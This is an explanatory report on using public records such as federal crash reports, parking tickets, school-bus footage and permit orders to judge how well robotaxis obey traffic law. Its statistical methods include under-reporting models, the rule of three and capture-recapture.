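# Using robotaxi collision and citation records to assess deployed rule compliance

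## Robotaxis, traffic rules and the public records about them

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver, within a defined area and under defined conditions. Several companies run robotaxis in American cities. The largest, Waymo, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Robotaxis have to follow the same traffic laws as other vehicles, and their mistakes often appear in public records such as crash reports, parking tickets, school bus videos, fire department complaints and recalls. Outsiders keep records like these on few other autonomous AI systems.

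Hardly any public records about robotaxis exist to measure how often a car breaks the law, although people on all sides of the robotaxi debate cite them. Federal regulators collect crash reports to help find defects, and cities issue parking tickets to keep curbs clear. What a record can prove depends on who made it, why they made it, and which rule was involved.

### The cars and the companies

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5 in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Level 2 systems, which millions of ordinary cars already have, steer and control speed, but a person has to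 watch the road throughout. Robotaxis work at Level 4, so nobody has to be ready to take over, and the system should bring the car to a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on. The car may drive only in particular places and conditions, called its operational design domain.

A Level 4 car can still receive remote assistance, which is advice from a distant human to a driverless vehicle that still does the driving itself. The questions can be very narrow. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. An agent in Michigan answered. A robotaxi's behavior on the road therefore depends partly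 on its software and partly on the people advising it, and an outsider usually cannot distinguish the two using only a ticket or a crash report.

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). By November it was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A CNN story from the same week, Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), gives the number as 13, which is probably the September figure. Bloomberg estimated that in September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in newer markets such as Denver and San Antonio, as Herger reports in *4 Millionen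 Fahrten pro Monat* (2026). Waymo was already giving 500,000 paid rides a week in March, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

Tesla comes second, and the size of its operation is harder to establish. Texas has published a register of driverless vehicles since May 28, 2026. On November 17 it listed 1,507 Tesla cars and 1,321 Waymo cars, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news item. But a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Two weeks later a crowd-sourced tracker, cited by Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, showed a little over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in the whole country, fewer than Tesla had registered in Texas alone. Kothari adds that Tesla did not say whether its 10 million miles include driving under human supervision. Waymo had passed 200 million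 miles by August. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, puts Waymo's weekly mileage nationally in late October at seven times Tesla's.

The other American fleets are small. When the Texas register opened, it listed 317 vehicles for Avride, 47 for Nuro and 35 for Amazon's Zoox, according to Quartz (2026). Zoox also runs a pilot in Las Vegas. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate driverless fleets in China, which the American records don't cover.

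Any count of incidents has to be read against this rapid growth. When the Texas register opened, it listed 577 Waymo cars and 42 Teslas, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Within six months, Waymo's number had more than doubled and Tesla's had grown about 36-fold. Complaints or tickets could have risen steeply over those months without any change in how the cars drove. A raw count leaves out exposure, which is the amount of activity behind it, such as miles driven or vehicles in service.

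### Four kinds of rule

Traffic law in the United States is mostly state law. Texas allows automated vehicles on the condition that the driving system complies with traffic law, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*. Traffic laws place some very different demands on a driving system.

Fixed rules, such as stopping at a red light or keeping clear of a fire hydrant when parking, are the easiest to state. They apply in the same place every day, so a company can mark the light and the hydrant on the car's map in advance. A good photograph is usually enough to tell whether the car complied.

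Yielding is different because it requires judgment. California's Vehicle Code requires a driver turning left to yield to oncoming vehicles that are close enough to be a hazard, and two honest witnesses can disagree about how close that is, since no line on the road marks the distance. The turn is unlikely to enter any record unless it ends in a crash or an officer sees it.

Temporary signs add another difficulty because the car's map is out of date. When a road crew closes a lane overnight with cones and a sign, the car has to use its sensors to recognize that a stretch of road it has driven many times is now off limits. Potter writes that on November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

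Robotaxis must also obey direct orders from officials. A police officer's hand signal overrides the traffic light, so the car has to recognize both the person's authority and the meaning of the gesture. Other orders are less obvious. In a traffic break, for example, highway patrol cars drive across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. The day after the Burlingame closure, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

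These groups overlap in some cases. The wording of the school-bus rule never changes, but the rule applies only while the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arms out, so for the car it works like a temporary sign. The Austin car handled the content of the rule, since it stopped, but it also had to detect whether the signals were active.

### Safety, compliance and fault

People often confuse safety, compliance and fault when they argue about robotaxis. Safety is about how likely the car's driving is to hurt someone, and how badly. Compliance is about whether the car obeys traffic and parking rules. A violation is any act that breaks one of these rules, even if no one records it or is harmed. Fault arises only after a crash, when police, insurers and courts ask whose conduct caused it.

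In Austin, the remote agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, which violates the Texas Transportation Code. There was no crash, so the question of fault never came up. The violation caused no harm that morning, but children were boarding the bus, and the rule exists because a child is sometimes in the road.

Lawful driving can also be dangerous. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a red light, the light turns green, and a truck on the cross street is plainly going too fast to stop. A careful human would wait, but a robotaxi that pulled out and was hit would not have broken a signal rule. California requires a driver with a green light to yield to traffic that is lawfully in the intersection, and a truck running a red light is not there lawfully. Most of the fault would fall on the truck driver, though a court might assign a share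 to the robotaxi's operator for not waiting.

Federal crash data include collisions in which the robotaxi broke no rule and omit violations that don't lead to a collision. If someone rear-ends a robotaxi stopped at a red light, the company has to file a report if the damage or injury is serious enough, even though the robotaxi did nothing wrong. The illegal pass in Austin fell outside the reporting order because there was no collision.

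Waymo says that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Potter notes, but California's regulator still barred them from freeways. The regulator was acting on one repeated failure in one setting, which is compatible with Waymo's figure because that figure is an average over all its driverless miles.

A compliance rate would directly measure how well a car obeys a rule. It is the number of times the car obeyed divided by the number of times the rule applied, such as the number of encounters with a stopped school bus. Public records seldom show how often a rule applied. For example, the stop-arm cameras on Austin's school buses capture vehicles that fail to stop, but not those that wait properly.

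### The agencies and their files

NHTSA regulates vehicles rather than driving, so it cannot ticket a car for running a red light. It can treat a pattern of such behavior as a safety defect, investigate it, and see that the company fixes the cars or takes them off the road. The company makes the fix through a recall, a formal filing that a vehicle has a safety defect. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update. NHTSA learns about crashes mainly through its Standing General Order (SGO), first issued in 2021, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

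The NTSB investigates events it selects, determines their probable cause, and issues nonbinding recommendations. It cannot order a recall or withdraw a permit, and a determination of probable cause is not a finding of legal fault. Waymo and the school district are both formal parties to the Austin inquiry.

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and to deploy driverless cars, and can restrict or withdraw them. It used that power to restrict freeway driving on November 11, 2026, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into construction zones, as KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger transport, decides whether the company may sell rides, can suspend that permission, and collects regular reports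 on the service.

In Texas, the Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) grants, restricts and revokes authorizations, while state and local police enforce traffic law on the road, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Companies certify their own cars as Level 4. The department also publishes closed complaints against each operator. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, a third-party tracker, showed none for Waymo as of September 1, 2026.

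Cities have the least formal power over robotaxis and much of the day-to-day contact with them. They cannot grant or cancel state permits, but they write parking tickets, run the police and fire departments whose crews encounter the cars on the job, and keep logs of problems. Since July 1, 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice of AV noncompliance, which reports a driverless car's alleged violation to its manufacturer.

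| Record | Who creates the entry | What triggers it | Does the company report on itself? | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report (SGO) | The company | A crash above a set level of damage or injury | Yes | Yes, though companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative |
| Notice of AV noncompliance | A California police officer | An alleged traffic violation | No, but the company passes the notice to the DMV | Not automatically |
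| Parking ticket | A city parking or police officer | A car parked illegally | No | Often, through city data or on request |
| School-bus footage | A camera on the bus; reviewers then check it | A vehicle passing the extended stop arm | No | Only when the district or an investigator releases it |
| Complaint or incident log | City staff, emergency crews, members of the public | Someone minding enough to report | No | In part; varies by city and state |
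| Defect investigation | NHTSA | Signs of a possible safety defect | No, but the company supplies data | Yes |
| Recall | The company | A safety defect, found by the company or by NHTSA | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB report | The NTSB | The board's decision to investigate | No, but the company can be a party | Yes |
| Permit order | A state regulator | A hazard or a breach of permit terms | No | Usually, sometimes days later |
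| Mileage and fleet filings | The company | A periodic or standing duty to file | Yes | Partly; depends on the state |

The last row covers exposure, which the other rows lack, but the data are patchy. NHTSA does not require companies to report under the SGO how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, and it warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for either. The Texas register lists cars but not their mileage. California has long published yearly reports of test mileage and disengagements (when a safety driver takes over), but companies have had to report disengagements only for testing, not for commercial service. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes a proposal to replace those reports with a wider set covering noncompliance notices, system failures, cars stuck in the road, hard braking, crashes, and miles driven in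 both testing and deployment. Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report, with some mileage by city, only in the autumn of 2026. Waymo has been releasing its driverless mileage for longer and has far more of it, so most of the per-mile rates that anyone can calculate for American robotaxis are for Waymo.

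## How recorded violations relate to actual rule-breaking

Mileage closes only part of the gap between a public record and a compliance rate. For a violation to appear in a file, a car has to meet a situation in which the rule applies, it has to break the rule, and a person or a device has to notice and make an entry. The expected number of entries is the product:

*expected records = opportunities × violation rate × detection probability*

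The violation rate is the share of opportunities in which the car broke the rule, or one minus the compliance rate. The detection probability is the chance that a violation ends up in one particular record. If a pedestrian sees a robotaxi roll through a stop sign but doesn't report it, that sighting doesn't enter any record. The probability also depends heavily on the rule. An illegally parked car may stay in place for an hour until a parking officer comes past, while an illegal left turn takes only seconds.

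Two fleets can have the same number of recorded violations even if one breaks the rule ten times as often as the other. Suppose each meets 10,000 stopped school buses in a year. The first illegally passes 1 percent of them, and bus cameras catch 5 percent of those 100 violations, which produces five records. The second illegally passes only 0.1 percent, but better cameras catch half of its ten violations, which also produces five records.

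Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with injuries and infections that never reach a register. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) describe the usual model in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*. Events occur at random around a true average, and each has some chance of being recorded, so the average recorded count is the true average multiplied by that chance. The same count could therefore come from few events with perfect reporting or many events with patchy reporting. In a simulation with 50 data points, the researchers could not tell even whether a factor that affected reporting made it more or less likely.

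Separating how often robotaxis break rules from how often those violations are recorded requires information beyond the recorded count. An analyst may know that reporting is complete in some places, or may have an independent estimate of the overall reporting rate. Brennan and colleagues mention a study of tuberculosis in Brazil whose results depended strongly on such an estimate. For robotaxis, a camera that watches one intersection around the clock could provide a subset with complete reporting, and so could the company's own driving logs.

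Some of these models also assume, as *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) does, that every occurrence is equally likely to be recorded, independently of the others. That is hard to accept for traffic. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine will probably draw a complaint, while one that rolls through a stop sign at three in the morning almost certainly won't, so a total that includes both kinds of violation mostly reflects the conspicuous ones.

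Public data usually give little beyond the number of recorded violations. Miles can stand in for opportunities to break a rule, but only if the cars being compared encounter situations where the rule applies about equally often per mile. A robotaxi working downtown meets far more crosswalks than a commuter on a rural highway. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data gathered for monitoring are not automatically a benchmark, because a raw count mixes the system's behavior with how much it operates, where it operates and which events the reporting process captures. They add that the operator often has the best exposure data and also an interest in the result. They don't think this invalidates a company's own analysis, but they want the company to disclose its definitions and assumptions, and they want independent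 replication where feasible.

Detection probability can also change over time. NHTSA raised the damage thresholds in its crash-reporting order in June 2025, so reports should have fallen even if the cars drove as before. Searching more actively has the opposite effect. In medicine, active surveillance and checklists turn up substantially more side effects than waiting for patients to mention them (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*). A city that opens a robotaxi complaint line should expect its count to rise for the same reason.

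### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers may seem to avoid the problem, since the flaws of a record ought to affect both. That works only if the record catches both equally well. When the two groups have had the same number of opportunities:

*recorded ratio = true ratio × detection ratio*

Each ratio here is the robotaxi figure divided by the human figure. In a hypothetical city, robotaxis and human drivers have driven the same number of miles and encountered the same number of situations where the rule applies.

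| | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded violations | 40 | 20 |
| Detection probability | 10% | 1% |
| Implied actual violations | 400 | 2,000 |

The robotaxis have twice as many recorded violations but broke the rule one fifth as often. In the formula, 2 = 0.2 × 10.

The result in this example depends entirely on the invented percentages, and different ones could reverse it. The formula also gives a threshold that requires no guesses. If the recorded ratio is 2, robotaxis break the rule more often than human drivers only if their violations are less than twice as likely to be recorded. Anyone who cites the ratio as evidence of worse driving is assuming, explicitly or not, that this condition holds.

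Robotaxi crashes are much more likely to be recorded than human drivers' crashes, and the gap is partly measurable. Robotaxis carry sensors and a data link, and NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) lists telematics (data the vehicle transmits) among the major sources of the crash reports it receives. Human drivers often don't report their crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, cite an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019 never reached the police, including about a third of those with injuries. They also read the federal reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles, some with safety drivers aboard, and judged that 78 percent were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to police. Comparing the raw federal count with police statistics would therefore mean comparing a nearly complete count of crashes with one that misses more than half.

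Research on police enforcement shows that citations can differ substantially from how people actually drive. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, which showed each driver's speed whether or not an officer was nearby. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding citation. The researchers found no discernible difference in how much the groups sped, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Someone with only the citation records would have concluded that minority drivers speed more. There seems to be no comparable measurement for robotaxi traffic violations.

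Police records may be distorted in a similar way because officers can recognize a robotaxi from a distance, but the direction of the distortion is not obvious. Some officers may watch the cars more closely, and others may not bother when there is no driver to pull over. California police had no dedicated form for a driverless car's moving violation until July 2026, so the detection ratio for police records there was probably below 1 before then. The ratio for complaints is probably well above 1, because few people write to the city about one human driver who double-parked.

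### The RAVE checklist

The *RAVE checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) is the most developed guidance on fair comparisons. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) drew up its 15 recommendations after academics, insurers and companies met in Washington in January 2024. Four of the 15 authors worked for Waymo. The checklist covers only crash rates, but most of its reasoning also applies to violations.

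Comparing robotaxis with human drivers mainly requires that both datasets count the same kinds of events and cover the same kinds of driving. If the robotaxis drive only on surface streets, the analyst should drop freeway driving from the human figures. If the human record omits minor crashes, the analyst can restrict both sides to crashes that are nearly always recorded, such as those that set off an airbag, or can adjust the human count upward to include the missing ones. Adjustment keeps more of the data but adds another uncertain estimate.

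Seemingly objective criteria can bias comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers. A human-driven car usually needs a tow truck because it is too damaged to drive, whereas a robotaxi may need one after a light knock that disables a sensor. Counting tow-aways would then make robotaxi crashes look more severe than they were. Comparisons can also be wrong because the rates use different units. Robotaxi rates count the vehicles involved in crashes, while some human benchmarks have counted crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so nationally the rate per vehicle is 1.8 times the rate per crash.

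For violations, the equivalent of the airbag criterion is a record collected the same way for both kinds of driver. A fixed red-light camera photographs any car that enters the intersection after the light turns red, whether or not anyone is at the wheel, so its detection ratio should be close to 1. If someone also counts the cars that stopped, the two counts give a compliance rate for each group, but few rules can be checked this way.

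Where bias remains, Scanlon and colleagues recommend rerunning the analysis under different assumptions, or choosing assumptions that understate the robotaxi's safety. In the hypothetical city, an analyst following this advice would not assume a tenfold detection ratio without evidence. The analyst could instead report the result at detection ratios of 1, 2 and 10, which would give true ratios of 2, 1 and 0.2.

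The checklist also asks for a measure of statistical uncertainty, because small counts can leave too much uncertainty to support a finding. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists that were serious enough to compare, so their uncertainty range ran from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate.

### Crashes as evidence of compliance

Robotaxi crash reports are poor evidence of whether the cars follow most rules, even though they are probably more complete than any file of violations. A violation enters a crash report only if it leads to a crash. The probability of that replaces the detection probability in the formula, and for most rules it is tiny.

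Suppose that each violation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, independently of the others. Then 500 violations cause 0.5 crashes on average, and the chance that they cause none is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent.

| Violations | Expected crashes | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% |

If one violation in 1,000 led to a recorded crash, a fleet could break a rule hundreds of times and probably have no recorded crashes from it. That rate is only illustrative, and the real one varies enormously between rules. Running a red light at speed is much more likely to end in a crash than stopping in a bus lane, so crash data are better evidence of compliance with traffic signals than with parking rules.

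A crash is also weak evidence that the automated vehicle broke a rule. Teoh and colleagues read 736 crash reports and judged that the automated vehicle was not the primary contributor in 657 of them. It may still have broken a rule in a few of those cases, but most of the reports concern other people's mistakes.

Scanlon and colleagues warn against extrapolating from minor crashes to severe ones, because the contributing factors may differ. The same caution applies to inferring crash risk from violations. For example, a software update that ended every rolling stop on empty streets would greatly improve compliance but might barely change the number of people hurt.

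### Empty records

A record with no violations is some evidence of compliance, but weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose observers watch 300 encounters between robotaxis and a stop sign and see no violations. If the true violation rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Rates much above 1 percent are therefore hard to reconcile with the observations, but lower rates remain quite possible.

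If *n* observed opportunities include no violation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the violation rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and lowering it to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. If a rule applies a million times a year across a fleet, a violation rate of 0.01 percent would mean 100 violations a year.

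The rule of three assumes that observers would have seen any violation that occurred. If each violation had only a 10 percent chance of being recorded, the violation rate could be as high as about 10 percent even if the file were empty after 300 encounters. In general, the upper limit is 3 divided by the product of the number of encounters and the detection probability. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglary. If 99 percent of a city's residents respond and report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10 percent of residents leaves much more doubt.

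Most robotaxi files with no recorded violations set no upper limit on the violation rate, because nobody knows how many opportunities the cars had to break the rules or what share of violations would have been detected. For example, the Texas file of closed complaints still had none against Waymo months after one of its cars illegally passed a school bus in Austin.

### Estimating the total from two lists

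When two records cover the same kind of event, the overlap between them can reveal roughly how much both have missed. Biologists developed the method, known as capture–recapture, to count fish and other animals. Suppose the police have a list of 30 robotaxi violations in a city, a complaint office has a list of 20, and 10 violations appear on both. The complaint office caught 10 of the 30 on the police list, or one third. If it caught one third of all violations, its 20 entries imply a total of 60:

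*estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60*

The two lists together contain 40 different violations, so about 20 would have escaped both.

The method can work well on official records. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, applied it to deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labor inspectorate recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register recorded 141, with 98 on both, which gives an estimate of 246. When the researchers combined four registers, they also counted 246. This match somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since some deaths may be missing from all four registers, and another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265. But both estimates were far closer to the combined count than the inspectorate's 171. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* used the method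 on road casualties in Bamako, Mali, and estimated twice as many victims as the police had reported.

Robotaxi records are harder to match than the Norwegian ones, which researchers could link by an 11-digit personal number. NHTSA's public crash data give only the month of each crash and withhold the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, and a passerby's complaint may include little more than a street name. Missed matches raise the estimate. If the analyst recognized only five of the ten shared violations, the estimate from the same lists would be 120.

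The other, more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes that being on one list makes a violation no more likely to be on the other. Publicity breaks that assumption. When a video of a robotaxi driving down the wrong side of the road spreads online, viewers complain to the city and the police open a file on the same event. Suppose the true total is still 60 and the lists have 30 and 20 entries, but publicity has raised the overlap from 10 to 15. The estimate falls to 40, which misses a third of the violations. The complaint office then appears to record half of all violations, when it actually records half of those the police already know about.

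The lists can overlap more than independent lists would, even if nobody passes information between them. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes communication between lists from dependence that arises from the events themselves. For example, a robotaxi stuck across streetcar tracks at noon is easier for anyone to notice than a brief illegal turn at night. According to *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019), such variation in how easily events are noticed biases the estimate when it affects both lists, but not when it affects only one and the lists are otherwise independent.

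Complaints would be better paired with a random sample of video than with police notices. If a city reviewed video from randomly chosen places and times, every violation would have the same chance of entering the sample, however unremarkable it was. The share of sampled violations that also appear in the complaints would then be a fair guide to how many the complaints miss. Without a sample like this, a capture–recapture estimate of robotaxi violations is best read as a probable minimum, and only if records of the same violation are matched well.

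### One fleet, one driver

The calculations so far treat each encounter as an independent trial. That is a tolerable approximation for 300 human drivers, whose lapses are mostly unrelated, but a much worse one for 300 robotaxis running the same software version. If the software misreads a particular arrangement of flashing lights, every car in the fleet is likely to misread it. Similarly, a car that handles an intersection correctly on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday.

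Repeated encounters therefore add less information than their number suggests. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent observations:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the total number of encounters, *m* is the number in each group of similar encounters, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 300 clean encounters consist of 30 at each of ten intersections and *ρ* is only 0.1, they provide as much information as about 77 independent encounters, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent. If *ρ* is 1, so that the outcome at each intersection is always the same, they provide as much information as ten, and the limit is about 26 percent.

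Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Light, weather and other traffic change from one encounter to the next, and the remote agent who advises a car may be right one day and wrong the next. Outsiders cannot determine the correlation from public records, but ignoring it makes any error range too narrow.

Because cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, twenty tickets at one corner may come from a single flaw, which one update could remove from every car. Twenty tickets to twenty human drivers would reflect twenty separate lapses, though a confusing sign may have contributed to them. An update can also introduce a flaw across the whole fleet, so a good record under one software version is weaker evidence about the next.

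### Testing whether a fix worked

Companies usually respond to a pattern of violations with new software. The natural way to judge whether an update helped is to compare violations per opportunity before and after it. Raw counts can make an update look more or less effective than it was. Suppose a fleet encountered school buses 600 times before an update and illegally passed them 12 times. After the update, a larger fleet encountered them 2,400 times and again illegally passed them 12 times. The count is the same, but the violation rate fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

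Suppose the update came just before the summer vacation, and in the following weeks the fleet met only 30 stopped buses and passed none illegally. At the old rate of 2 percent, the chance of no violations in 30 encounters is about 55 percent, so this result is little evidence of improvement. By the rule of three, it would take about 150 encounters without a violation to make the old rate implausible. They should be spread over different streets, buses and times of day, because 150 encounters with the same bus at the same stop would be a much easier test.

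A before-and-after comparison can estimate the relative change in violations without knowing the detection probability. If the same cameras and reviewers catch the same share of violations in both periods, that share cancels out. But if news coverage of the problem makes reviewers look harder in the second period, they may catch a larger share, and a real improvement can look like no change.

Companies tend to release a fix after an unusually bad stretch, when the number of violations tends to fall anyway, so a drop after the fix doesn't show that it worked. A comparison group helps separate the two effects. If the update reaches one city a month before another, the second city's record for that month shows what would have happened without it. Violations by human drivers at the same cameras can reveal changes in the roads or in how footage is reviewed.

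Comparing violations before and after a software update requires knowing which version each car was running. NHTSA reported in 2022 that several companies had asked it to keep the version field in their crash reports confidential. Without the version, an analyst has to use the announced date of the update and leave out the weeks in which some cars may still have had the old software. The records also usually omit how often cars had the opportunity to break a rule, as Austin's school-bus footage does.

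## Crash reports and comparisons with human drivers

Companies have reported automated-vehicle crashes to California since 2014 and to the federal government since 2021. These reports are the oldest and most closely studied public record of robotaxi behavior. Researchers have mostly used them to compare robotaxis' crash rates with those of human drivers, and the results for Waymo are very favorable. The reports are much less informative about whether the cars obey traffic law.

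### How a crash enters the federal record

A company's duty to file a federal report starts when it learns of a crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), information from any source counts, including the car's sensors, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must act even on unconfirmed allegations. The order named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), and many of them make ordinary cars with Level 2 systems.

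The company then checks whether the event fits the order's definition of a crash. A vehicle must have hit another road user or property, with actual or alleged damage, injury or death. The robotaxi can count as involved without touching anything, for example if someone alleges that it braked suddenly and made one car swerve into another. The crash must have happened on a publicly accessible road, and the ADS must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash.

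The deadline depends on how serious the crash was and, for the most minor ones, on which vehicle did the hitting.

| What happened | When the report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five calendar days of the company learning of it |
| None of these, but the damage probably exceeds $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month |
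| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the robotaxi hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the robotaxi | No report |

The report is an online form that covers details such as the type of road, the car's speed and movement before the crash, the worst injury, and whether police are investigating. The company also describes what happened in a free-text narrative. If it later learns something materially different about a crash in the five-day group, it has to file an update. But NHTSA does not require it to look for new information, so an injury that appears the next day may never be added to the report unless someone tells the company.

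NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with some information withheld. A company may claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company puts brackets around the words it wants to withhold, and the public file shows a redaction mark in their place. The words stay hidden unless NHTSA's chief counsel rejects the claim.

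Companies that fail to report crashes face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA has enforced the order against Cruise, a former robotaxi company owned by General Motors, for not fully reporting a pedestrian crash. NHTSA does not independently verify each report, but it compares the reports it receives with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints to look for missing crashes.

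### What changed in June 2025

The original order covered almost any physical contact. One company, for example, reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reporting of the same crash. NHTSA explained that it rarely finds anything to investigate in minor collisions where another driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

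The threshold mostly removes crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi, so it also changes the mix of crashes that remain. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 68 of them, or 9 percent. In another 528, it was not the striking vehicle and the crash was too minor for a reasonable person to report to police. If the new rule had removed all 528, the automated vehicle would have been the striking vehicle in 33 percent of the rest, with no change in driving. The actual effect must be smaller, since the rule keeps some of those crashes, including any that involve a cyclist. Anyone who compares the share of crashes that robotaxis "caused" before and after June 2025 will probably find an increase that comes at least partly from the change in reporting rules.

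Even with the threshold, NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on ADS vehicles. Teoh and colleagues found 977 separate incidents in the first three and a half years.

### California's form OL 316 and its replacement

California's older reporting rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, gave a company ten days to report on form OL 316 any collision that caused an injury or any amount of property damage. The rule applied to cars operating under a testing permit, so it did not cover robotaxis in commercial service under a deployment permit.

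New rules took effect on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies now file five-day reports, updates and monthly reports for both testing and deployment, using a new template that follows the federal order. The template appears to have replaced OL 316. California's data therefore now include crashes from commercial service but no longer include many minor crashes, so counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

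The California DMV also now receives more data than the public does. It requires the full content of each federal report and can demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Companies must keep those data for three years. If the federal government rescinds its reporting order, companies in California must keep reporting under the order's June 2025 terms. Companies with deployment permits must also report each vehicle's autonomous mileage every quarter, with the first report due by September 30, 2026. The DMV can combine the mileage and crash reports to calculate crash rates for every company in the state, including those that publish little themselves.

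### The argument over renewing the federal order

NHTSA needs periodic approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information from companies. In 2026, it asked to extend that approval for another three years. Its first notice received 14 comments, most of them supportive.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported renewal but objected to the redactions. It argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. It also objected to limiting the reporting duty to crashes a company knows about, because a company can limit what it learns. Ford collected data on how drivers used BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, but had not designed its data collection program to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. Consumer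 Reports wanted the duty to cover any company with the technical means to detect crashes.

NHTSA kept its definition and replied that the definition already covers information from any source. That doesn't really answer the objection, because Ford had no information from any source for two weeks. The gap matters less for robotaxis, since the company owns or manages the fleet and the cars send it data continuously. It would matter more if people could buy their own driverless cars.

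The car industry's objections were almost the opposite. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers as well as developers of automated vehicles, opposed continuing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA had underestimated the cost, because a carmaker has to check every crash it hears about to find the few it must report. It wanted to end reporting for Level 2 systems and for crashes with under $1,000 of damage, and to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a European rule. It said it would support a national data repository if states and cities could no longer demand their own reports.

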